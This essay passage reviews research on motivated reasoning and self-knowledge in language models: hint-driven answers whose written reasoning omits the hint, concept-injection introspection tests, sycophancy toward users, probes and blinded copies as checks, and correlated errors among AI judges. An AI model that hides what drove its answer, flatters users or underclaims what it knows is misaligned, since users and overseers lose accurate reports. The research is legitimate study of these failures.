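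This differs from ordinary motivated reasoning. People who want to reach a conclusion usually hold evidence against it to a higher standard, whereas Gemma gave such evidence too much weight. Wishful thinking also can't explain why Gemma stuck to its first answer, since there is no reason to prefer one latitude to another. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their first answers when they could see them, and GPT-4o overreacted to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues could not check o1-preview for overreaction because its developer does not release the necessary figures. All these models are now old, and in Smolin and Wilder's tests the newer and more capable models behaved more consistently, though those tests did not involve disagreement.

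### Reasons written after the answer

Researchers can ask a language model the same question with and without a temptation. The shipowner can't be tested this way, because he can't go back and judge his ship again with repairs free of charge. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint toward one of the options. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had apparently already given, or a tag in the text marking one option as correct.

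Mirtaheri and Belkin called the model's reasoning motivated if it switched to the hinted option, and called its answer aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. The two can be hard to tell apart from the written reasoning, because a model that follows a hint often argues for the option on its merits without mentioning the hint. For hints from an expert or a tag, the researchers removed cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint.

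They then trained probes, which are small statistical programs that learn to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One set of probes used the activations from before the model had written any reasoning to predict whether that reasoning would be motivated. Given one motivated case and one other case, these probes gave the motivated case the higher score 65% to 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the harder task of separating motivated answers from aligned ones, they did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that was given all of the finished reasoning. Probes that used the activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

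In one case, Qwen3-8B chose A without a hint and B when a tag marked B as correct. Its reasons for B never mentioned the tag. GPT-5-nano detected nothing wrong, but the probe scored the case 0.95 for motivated reasoning.

Information about the hint also remained inside the model. On one set of questions, a probe's accuracy at identifying the option an expert had recommended was 99% at the start of Qwen's reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. This suggests that the model returned to the hint as it settled on an answer, although its written steps did not show this.

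However, "motivated" here means only that a hint changed the answer. Following an expert can be sensible, though reasoning that leaves the expert out is misleading. The result can be explained without assuming that Qwen wanted B to be right. A probe also needs many training examples, which researchers must first sort by asking each question with and without the hint, and it may not recognise subtler influences that nobody planted. It could be detecting signs that accompany motivated reasoning but play no part in it. The three models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, are also very small by current standards, and a stronger model reading the text alone might have caught more than GPT-5-nano did.

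### Beliefs about the self that training instils

Training can also change what a model appears to believe about itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on Aaron Beck, whose theory underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. Beck held that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, affects what a person notices, how she explains events and whether she tries. The researchers trained six versions of each of ten models on short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version learned from about 340 reactions that expressed one belief: that the speaker was worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

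The models answered a questionnaire that describes 96 situations and offers six replies to each, one for each belief. The training had covered only immediate reactions, but the models also shifted toward the trained belief on questions about what they would do, what they would remember and why things had happened. Averaged across the six beliefs, they chose the matching reply 31% to 41% of the time on these questions, up from 17% before training.

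In three of the models, the researchers also tested behaviour unrelated to the questionnaire. When factual questions came with an "I don't know" option, versions trained to believe they were incapable chose it more often than versions trained to believe they were capable. Without the option, the two versions got about equally many questions right, so the difference was not due to knowledge. On questions that both had answered correctly, the "incapable" version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as the "capable" one to say that it didn't know when the option was available. It was also more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong.

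These figures compare opposite beliefs with each other, so they do not separate the effect of making one version timid from the effect of making the other bold. Other predictions from Beck's theory failed. For instance, training a model to believe it was unlovable had no clear effect on its behaviour. "Belief" may also be the wrong word. Wu and colleagues use it only for a pattern of responses and make no claim about experience. They found that the pattern depended little on the situation, but they did not test whether contrary evidence would change it. The ten models had between 1.7 billion and 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and included recent ones such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but all had been released by their developers for anyone to download and retrain.

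If these are beliefs, they are not comforting ones. A model that has learned to call itself incapable is more like the jealous husband than the hopeful businesswoman, though its mistake comes from sentences someone else chose rather than from fear. Anyone who relied on its "I don't know" would underestimate what it can do, and would discover this only by removing that option and checking its answers.

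## AI systems: whether they can report their own states

A developer who worried that training had made a model timid or too eager to please could save a lot of testing by asking the model, but only if its answer was based on the state in question. Language models learn from many human descriptions of introspection, so they can produce convincing ones without introspecting.

### What would count as introspection

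Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its own state introspective:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
3. That dependence runs inside the model, and not through text the model has already written.
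4. The description rests on a representation of the state itself, such as "a thought about love", and is not just an impulse to say "love".

A model that calls itself a language model is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training, which would fail the second condition. A model that writes at length about the sea and then says it seems preoccupied with the sea fails the third, because any reader could conclude the same from the text.

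The fourth condition is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The sentence is true, and the state caused it, but the model had registered nothing about itself before the word appeared. Lindsey says his experiments give only indirect evidence on this point.

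A model's reports about its own past states need extra care. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a game in which a model has to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several turns later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. If the model always picks its most likely word until that question, and only the final answer involves chance, repeated games can end in different numbers even though the model's state was identical in all of them before the question. The model therefore can't have settled on 7 in one game and 4 in another beforehand. Similarly, a model's reason for an earlier choice may not exist until someone asks for it.

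### Planting a thought

Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, so he could alter Claude's activations directly and see whether its reports changed. The experiment has five steps:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust". Record its activations just before it replies, and subtract the average of its activations for other words. The result is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the concept of dust.
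2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and that they will do so on some trials.
3. Add the vector to the activations at one layer, or stage of processing, from just before the trial until the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Have another model grade the reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, claim a detection before it mentions the concept, and name the concept correctly.

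Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Across 100 control trials, the publicly released models never reported an injected thought when there was none, although some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests often did. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so they weren't just making it more agreeable.

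When a model misses most injected thoughts but never gives a false alarm, its "yes" is much more informative than its "no". Suppose half of 1,000 trials contain an injected thought, and the model detects 20% of the injected thoughts. It answers "yes" 100 times and is always right. It answers "no" 900 times, but 400 of those trials contain an injected thought. A "no" therefore lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

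In one failed trial, Lindsey planted "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Successful replies also contained details that nobody could check. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing. Lindsey counts only the detection and the name of the concept as verified. The model also needed a warning to do well. When Lindsey left the warning out and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the planted concept.

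In another experiment, he inserted "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense. Opus 4.1 then said the word was an accident. But when he also planted the concept of bread in its activations before that reply, it accepted the word as intended. So the model seems to have consulted its earlier internal state, and not only the text, to judge whether it had meant the word. Someone who tampers with that state can therefore make the model defend a reply it did not write, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended faces they hadn't chosen.

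### Knowing that something changed

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Llama's best figures were 32% and 13%. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50.

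The most common wrong answer from both models was "apple", which made up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21% of Llama's. The others tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models could detect even roughly what was in their activations, their wrong answers should have been related to it, as when someone who can't quite remember the word "trumpet" says "trombone".

Further tests separated detecting a thought from naming it. Putting the concept word in the model's previous reply helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected about as many thoughts as before but mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones, perhaps because the continuing injection needed time to steer the model away from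 answering "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people get a real signal that something has happened and then make up a story about what it was.

Some of the detections may not be real either. At one setting where Qwen did well, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than either of these, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions does not explain the whole effect at that setting. At many other layers, though, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as that it had itself.

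A model's denials can mislead too. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal scores could reveal an injection that its written answer denied. Lederman and Mahowald found the same in trials where their models answered no. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers suppressed them.

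Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had planted, roughly half of what is needed to tell all nine apart. Lederman and Mahowald reply that planting a concept makes the model more likely to name it, whether or not the model has recognised anything. The objection is fair, but what researchers plant does affect whether a model detects it. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice". It detected random vectors only when they were much stronger, and then in just 9 of 100 trials. However, a model can be more sensitive to some things than to others without identifying any of them.

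### Whether the tests show introspection at all

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that a test of introspection must meet two requirements. The model must be unable to pass using only the input, and passing must require it to represent its own states, not merely have them.

Singh and colleagues first examined tests in which a model sees sentences with labels computed from its activations, then has to predict the labels of new sentences. The sentences describe actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her. Models do well at this, but they may not need knowledge of their own activations to do so. Simple classifiers that the researchers trained on the input alone, before the model had processed it, did as well as the model or better. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped,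 the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

The same thing happened in a test of whether models can report how strongly their stored knowledge competes with a false statement in the prompt. For example, a model may have stored that the capital of France is Paris, while the prompt states that it is Rome. A classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome" did as well as the models or better.

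This criticism doesn't apply to concept injection, because the text is the same whether or not researchers inject a concept. Singh and colleagues therefore added what they call a gaslight condition. They left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. When the only possible answers were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought. The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did about as well as chance and leaned toward reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

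The mistake is understandable when the model has only two answers to choose from, because the prompt probably did put it in an unusual state and the correct answer wasn't one of the two. The version with three answers is stronger evidence, but it tests whether a model knows where a state came from. A man who wakes up anxious may be right about his anxiety without knowing whether coffee or the news caused it. Singh and colleagues accept this distinction. Their deeper objection is that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The report would be accurate and would depend on the program's internal state, but nobody would say the program was reflecting on itself. They conclude that the experiments don't show introspection, but they don't conclude that models lack it. They could not test Claude, because outsiders have no access to its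 activations.

### What the mechanism looks like

One way to answer this objection is to find out what happens inside a model between the injection and the report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced detection in one model to two stages. Early features respond to an injection and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "no".

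Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models where a change had occurred, because Hahami and colleagues had found that injections can make a model more likely to answer yes. Each prompt listed ten words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or made no change, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". They scored only the first piece of the answer, so that nothing the model had already written in its answer could affect the result.

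| Model | Right position when there was an injection | "None" when there was not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. The scores are inflated because Zou and colleagues kept only the concepts that had worked best in a preliminary round. Llama also falsely reported an injection in more than a third of the trials without one.

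Zou and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. A group of 32 "gate heads" affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it gave. To separate the two roles, they copied the gate heads' output from a trial with an injection at one position and the router heads' output from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' trial 38% to 40% of the time and the position from the gate heads' trial 3% to 5% of the time.

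This partly answers Singh and colleagues. The text was identical in the trials with and without an injection, so the input can't explain the answers. The models also did badly when the researchers wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting it, and when they injected random vectors of the same size, so neither an odd word nor a big disturbance was enough for them to do well. But a stray word is a much weaker distraction than an instruction to be obsessed, and Zou and colleagues did not offer "someone manipulated the text" as an answer.

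These findings also do not show that the gate heads represent the model's own state. A burglar alarm can also have separate parts for detecting that a window is open and showing which one. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the report depends on the change, stays internal and is not a direct translation of it into words. This definition is reasonable but weaker than the one Singh and colleagues had in mind, so the disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Zou and colleagues also leave open whether the same heads respond to other kinds of disturbance, and the largest model they tested had 12 billion parameters.

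Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, give a reason to be less impressed by models that can locate a change in their own activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers have published copies from many stages of its training, and compared how often the model and a very simple probe identified the altered sentence. Early in training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model 90%.

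Even before the network was trained, when its weights were random, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. An untrained network can therefore carry a trace of where someone tampered with it. The trained model still had to learn to use such a trace, and apparently did so without anyone teaching it this task. But reading a trace that a simple classifier can find is a modest achievement, and it doesn't show that the model can inspect the rest of its processing. The 90% was also a best case, with an injection at the first layer four times the size of a typical activation. At a slightly later layer, the model's accuracy was 38%. Rubin and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out introspection.

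The mechanistic studies show that some reports depend on internal changes that the text does not reveal, which meets the first requirement. None shows that a model represents those changes as facts about itself, so the second requirement remains open.

### Which states a model can put into words

A state can affect what a model does without being available for it to report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that are available, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer they calculated

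J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, from which the model produces its next word. J measures how a small change in h would affect what the model says, then or later. Averaging over 1,000 texts removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves a general readiness to say particular words. Each word in the model's vocabulary then has its own direction in the activations.

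When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was strong just before it answered "Soccer". When they swapped that direction for the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". They also made concept vectors using Lindsey's method and split each into a part built from these word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. Swapping just that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so 5% of the time. Most of the model's representation of a concept therefore contributed very little to reporting it.

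Gurnee and colleagues also ran an injection test, but they began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so it only had to name the thought. Without an injection, its most likely answer was "elephant". When they injected a direction for "lightning" while the model read the question, it answered "lightning". They had chosen that direction because it makes the model likely to say the word, so the result need not contradict Lederman and Mahowald. The more interesting finding is that the model did not say "lightning" until the point in the reply where it had to name the thought.

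They also found that a model used some information it did not have ready to report. The model continued a story in the past tense, but the word "past" was not among its active word directions as it read. When they asked the model when the events took place, "past" became active. A question can therefore sometimes make a state reportable, although asking the stocking shoppers about position did not.

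Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, likens the processing a model cannot report to the brain activity that adjusts a person's posture. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. Its method is approximate and mostly finds concepts that fit into a single word, so it may miss a thought such as "I think this because you would like it to be true."

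### Claims about character

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) gave 24 models a questionnaire about how altruistic they were, then 17 choices between a selfish option and a generous one, such as whether to relax on a free Saturday or help a neighbour move. The models rated their own altruism at 77.5% on average but chose the generous option 65.6% of the time. Eighteen rated themselves more than five percentage points above their conduct. Grok-4-fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% and generous choices 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's self-rating was slightly lower than its rate of generous choices.

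The 12-point average gap is hard to interpret because the two percentages measure different things. The 77.5% is an average self-rating of 5.65 on a seven-point scale, converted to a percentage, and a self-rating of 5.65 is not a prediction of being generous in 77.5% of cases. The 65.6% depends on which choices Andric included. Choosing between keeping $100 and donating all of it is a harder test of generosity than deciding whether to split $10 evenly, so a different mix could have widened the gap or removed it. The models were also advising an imaginary friend, and someone might reasonably give up their own Saturday without telling a friend to do the same.

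The correlation between the altruism that models claimed and the altruism they showed is more informative. It was 0.36, which with 24 models is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The results give no good reason to trust a model's description of its character, but they also don't show that it has a flattering illusion about itself. Andric uses "overconfidence" only for the mismatch between the two scores. Asking each model to predict its own choices in the same 17 situations would be a better test.

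### Planted thoughts and biased conclusions

To detect a planted concept, a model has to register something that would not normally be there, but to detect bias in its own conclusion, it would have to recognize that it would have judged the same evidence differently if another answer had been more welcome. Researchers have tested the detection of planted concepts many times, but in the injection experiments described here, they never asked a model whether the injection had distorted its judgment about something else.

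The closest evidence comes from models trained to have a particular tendency. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to take risks could describe themselves as risk-takers. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models could then report those weights accurately. This is encouraging because a bias also involves giving some things too much weight. But the models may have been recalling what they had learned about themselves in training rather than observing how they reached each decision.

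Researchers could test a model's self-reports directly by giving it a hint toward a wrong answer, letting it answer, and then asking whether the hint had changed its answer. They could check its reply by asking a copy the original question without the hint. The rationalisation probes measured what an outsider can detect, not what the model can report.

Models that can detect planted concepts may still fail to detect biases they acquired in training. Singh and colleagues suspect that models detect a planted concept because it makes their state unusual. If so, the same mechanism would miss a bias that is always present. For example, a model that training has made lenient toward pleasing answers is in its ordinary state when it gives one.

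## Outside checks: what can catch an illusion its holder cannot see

Someone else can check whether a model is lenient toward pleasing answers, even if the model cannot detect this itself. They can put the same question to a fresh copy of the model, without revealing which answer would please, and compare the two answers.

An outside check helps to the extent that its mistakes don't depend on how comforting the belief is. A surveyor who misses one rotten ship in ten by oversight is useful to Clifford's shipowner, but a more skilled surveyor who wants the owner's business may not be. Agreement between checkers is weak evidence if they share the same bias. The biologists Ruxton and Colegrave imagine themselves grading students' talks from opposite sides of a lecture theatre. If both care too much about blind procedures and too little about sample size, they will agree on the wrong marks.

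Independence can come from withholding information, as with the fresh copy, or from a prediction written down before the outcome was known. It can also come from people with different wishes, or from a physical test such as drilling into a ship's timbers.

### A copy that does not know

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can ignore a fact that might bias them. They adapted 65 scenarios from earlier work by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, each ending in a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions, which combined two genders with four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither. The answer to the ninth showed what the model would decide if it were really blind to race and gender. They tested GPT-4.1 and the much smaller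 Qwen2.5-7B, both of which are now old.

The researchers measured answers in logits, using the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Zero means the two are equally likely, and each extra logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. GPT-4.1's ordinary answers differed from its blinded answers by 3.85 logits on average, a factor of about 47 in the odds. If the blinded model were undecided, a shift that large would make it 98% likely to say yes or 98% likely to say no, depending on the direction of the shift.

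Christian and Mazor then tried several ways of getting the models to disregard race and gender. The table shows the average distance from the blinded answers, in logits.

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
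| Consider only this redacted version (in the same conversation) | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The request to imagine not knowing moved them furthest, leaving GPT-4.1's odds off by a factor of about 10,000. GPT-4.1 also sometimes overcorrected. In a scholarship scenario, it ordinarily favoured men by 0.67 logits, but it favoured women by 1.95 logits when it tried to answer as if it didn't know.

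A large gap in logits does not always change a decision. If the blinded model puts yes ahead by 10 logits (about 22,000 to 1), a shift of 3.85 toward no still leaves yes ahead by about 470 to 1. The blinded copy also seems to have answered without the extra instructions, so their wording may account for some of the added distance. The instructions did reduce the average differences between groups, although the first three left both models favouring Black people. A model can treat groups more equally and still move away from its blinded answers if it becomes more likely to say yes to everyone, which is partly what happened.

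Next, the researchers gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When they were told only to avoid discriminating, they almost never used it. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but in up to a third of its prompts a pronoun revealed the gender.

Christian and Mazor gave the models a properly blinded answer to see what they would do with it. Both models usually adopted it. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with any of the instructions alone, and no group had a significant advantage.

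The second half of the study concerned sycophancy. The models read both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, and had to choose a side. The researchers kept the accounts the same but changed their order and which one they labelled as the user's. Making a party the user raised the log odds of siding with that party by 9.34 for GPT-4.1 and 16.10 for Qwen. In a dispute that GPT-4.1 would otherwise find evenly balanced, it would favour the user by about 107 to 1, whichever side the user is on.

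Qwen's bias toward the user stayed above 11 logits under every instruction. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits, but telling it not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 logits against the user. A copy that was given only letters for the parties, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", could not favour the user. Giving the models this copy's verdict reduced sycophancy much more than any instruction did, but a significant amount remained.

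Some bias remained because the models could override the copy's verdicts. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that did not. (Qwen showed the same pattern, but its published rates of 94% and 89% are inconsistent with its published overall rate of 85%.) Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. "Knowingly" may be too strong, since flattery can't explain why GPT-4.1 also rejected 17% of the verdicts that favoured the user. But every override leaves a record that someone can inspect, while a single biased answer is hard to tell from an unbiased one.

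Blinding also works only if someone knows which fact to hide. If training had made a model side with whichever roommate wrote more politely, the copy would do the same unless someone thought to hide the difference in politeness.

### Considering the opposite

People who already know a study's result can still ask how they would have judged the study if the result had been different. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this strategy in two experiments, with 150 participants according to a catalogue summary. One experiment used evidence about whether the death penalty deters murder, and the other looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

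In *How to overcome bias*, Stafford (2017) describes an experiment in which some participants were told to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had supported the other side. The first group was as biased as participants in the original version of the experiment, who had no such instructions. The second group did not rate the studies they agreed with more highly, and their views did not become more extreme.

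Telling someone to be fair changes little if she already thinks she is being fair. Telling her to imagine the opposite result gives her a specific task. A supporter of the death penalty who praises a study for its large sample has to ask whether she would have mentioned the sample if the study had found no deterrence. An observer must answer the same question to detect a comforting illusion, though she still has to use her own judgment to answer it.

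Later results are less impressive. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered some inflated ratings of a supplier by about a third of a standard deviation and left others unchanged. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* describes an experiment in which 293 people judged an innocent suspect, and those told to try to falsify their beliefs were no more accurate about his guilt. Imagining oneself as an opponent may even backfire. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* reports three experiments with 2,734 people in which doing so made them less open to the opposing view when they then had to argue for it. Considering the opposite takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying, but not relying on alone.

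### Hiding the answer from the analyst

Besides imagining a different result, scientists can hide the real one from themselves. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines a blind analysis as a measurement made without looking at the answer. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) point out that blind analysis also helps researchers consider the opposite of what they expect.

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a habit that shows why outside checks are needed. A physicist compares her result with the accepted value. If they disagree, she looks for mistakes in her analysis, usually finds some, and stops looking once the results agree. Every mistake she corrects may be real, but she never finds the ones that pushed her result toward the accepted value.

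One remedy is a hidden offset. Suppose a researcher expects 5.0 and her data give 6.2. A computer program adds a secret number, say 3.7, so she sees 9.9 and cannot tell whether the result is close to what she expected. She corrects mistakes until she is satisfied with the method, and only then subtracts the 3.7. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results (2020)*, an analysis is fully blind only if the team agrees to accept whatever comes out without changing any step.

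SciTechDaily reports that the physicist Stephan Schlamminger measured the strength of gravity without knowing a number he needed to calculate his result, which was kept in a sealed envelope. He opened the envelope during a talk and was relieved to find that the number was large and negative, as he had hoped. Later that day he realised that it was too large, and that his result did not match an earlier French experiment. He and his colleagues spent two more years on the analysis. They could have used that time to adjust their result towards the French one, but the value they published was still 0.0235% lower.

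Drug Discovery and Development's *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (2015) describes a biology review in which experiments without blinding gave results 27% stronger than blind ones. Some of that difference may arise because careful researchers are more likely to use blinding, so it is hard to tell how much bias blinding itself prevents.

In physics, *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies (2014)* points to periods when published measurements barely varied and then jumped by several standard deviations. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments (2023)* objects that the jumps came with new measuring techniques, so they are not clear evidence of bias. New techniques explain the jumps well, but they explain less well why the earlier measurements agreed so closely, unless physicists had overstated their errors. The same paper warns that blinding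 can make it harder to find faults in an experiment or notice something unexpected.

### Keeping score of forecasts

The businesswoman can't hide her sales figures from herself, but she can write down her forecast before they arrive. Weather forecasters do this every day. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes forecasters' accuracy about the chance of rain as remarkable and suggests that constant, unambiguous feedback is one reason.

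In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score such forecasts. The score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the businesswoman says in each of 20 months that sales are 80% likely to beat a stated target, and they beat it in 12, she scores 0.04 for each success and 0.64 for each failure, an average of 0.28. She would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time, and 0.24 by saying 60%.

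The score gives her no reason to shade her forecast. If the true chance is q and she states p, her average score will be

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. So a hopeful forecast will score worse in the long run, even if it feels better.

Twelve successes in 20 could be bad luck, but if her 80% estimate had been right and the months were independent, she would have done this badly about 3% of the time. To find out whether comfort is the problem, she should also score the events she hopes for separately from those she fears, since the errors could cancel out in a combined record. The method can test whether she is too hopeful about next month's sales, but it can't test beliefs that events won't settle clearly and fairly soon, such as whether her father loved her best.

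### Checkers who share mistakes

Other people can catch mistakes that a person would repeat however often she checked. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015), in *Many hands make tight work*, recall publishing evidence that noble-sounding German surnames, such as König (king), helped people's careers. Uri Simonsohn was sceptical and asked for their data. They reran their analysis and got the same result, but Simonsohn used a better method and found no effect. They accepted that he was right.

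Twenty-nine teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams could correct one another's methods, but they all depended on the same ratings of skin colour, which two people had made from photographs. If those ratings were wrong, even unanimous agreement wouldn't have revealed it.

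AI systems that check each other have a similar problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with an answer key. They summarised the effect of shared errors with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In the main group, which consisted of five small models used in two ways each, ρ was 0.206. Those ten judges were therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more would not help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a thousand judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than five.

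The table compares three other groups on 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eight of these and three Gemini models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but voting barely improved on their average accuracy because they tended to be wrong about the same pairs. They still did slightly better than the more varied group of eleven, so greater independence does not always make up for lower accuracy. Some of their shared errors may be faults in the answer key, since accurate judges would all disagree with a wrong key. Hossain and colleagues found that random faults in the key made little difference to the correlation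 among the ten weaker judges, but such faults could matter more for judges that are nearly always right.

A second opinion from another company's model may not be much more independent than one from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* found that models from the same developer shared more errors. In Hossain's tests, however, the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. Changing the type of system may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors. These studies did not test for comforting errors, but models trained on similar human ratings could also share a tendency to please.

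### Checking a mathematical discovery

Suppose a man has spent three weeks talking to a chatbot, as Allan Brooks did, and now believes he has found a fast way to factor very large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used online. He can check the method in several ways.

| Check | What it removes | What could still mislead him |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again in the same conversation | Nothing | Everything that misled him before |
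| A fresh session with the same model | The conversation history | The model's training and the way he asks |
| A model from another company | The history and some of the model's errors | Errors the models share and the way he asks |
| A mathematician | The chatbot's influence and his own hopes | His choice of whom to ask and what to show |
| Factoring a number someone else has chosen | Everyone's opinion of the method | His excuses if it fails |

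If someone asks a chatbot to check his method in a fresh session but begins by saying that he has made an exciting discovery, the check is only partly blind. It would be better to present the method as a stranger's and ask for the first mistake in it. He could also submit a version with errors he has added on purpose. If the chatbot praises that too, its praise of the original is no evidence that the method works.

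A mathematician is a better check, but she may be too busy to reply, and her silence wouldn't mean the work is important. The last check needs only a friend with a computer. The friend secretly picks two prime numbers of 300 digits each, multiplies them and gives him the product. No publicly known method could recover the primes in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. If his method works, he can find them, and anyone can check his answer by multiplying them. He has to run the method on his own computer, because a chatbot could invent a successful result.

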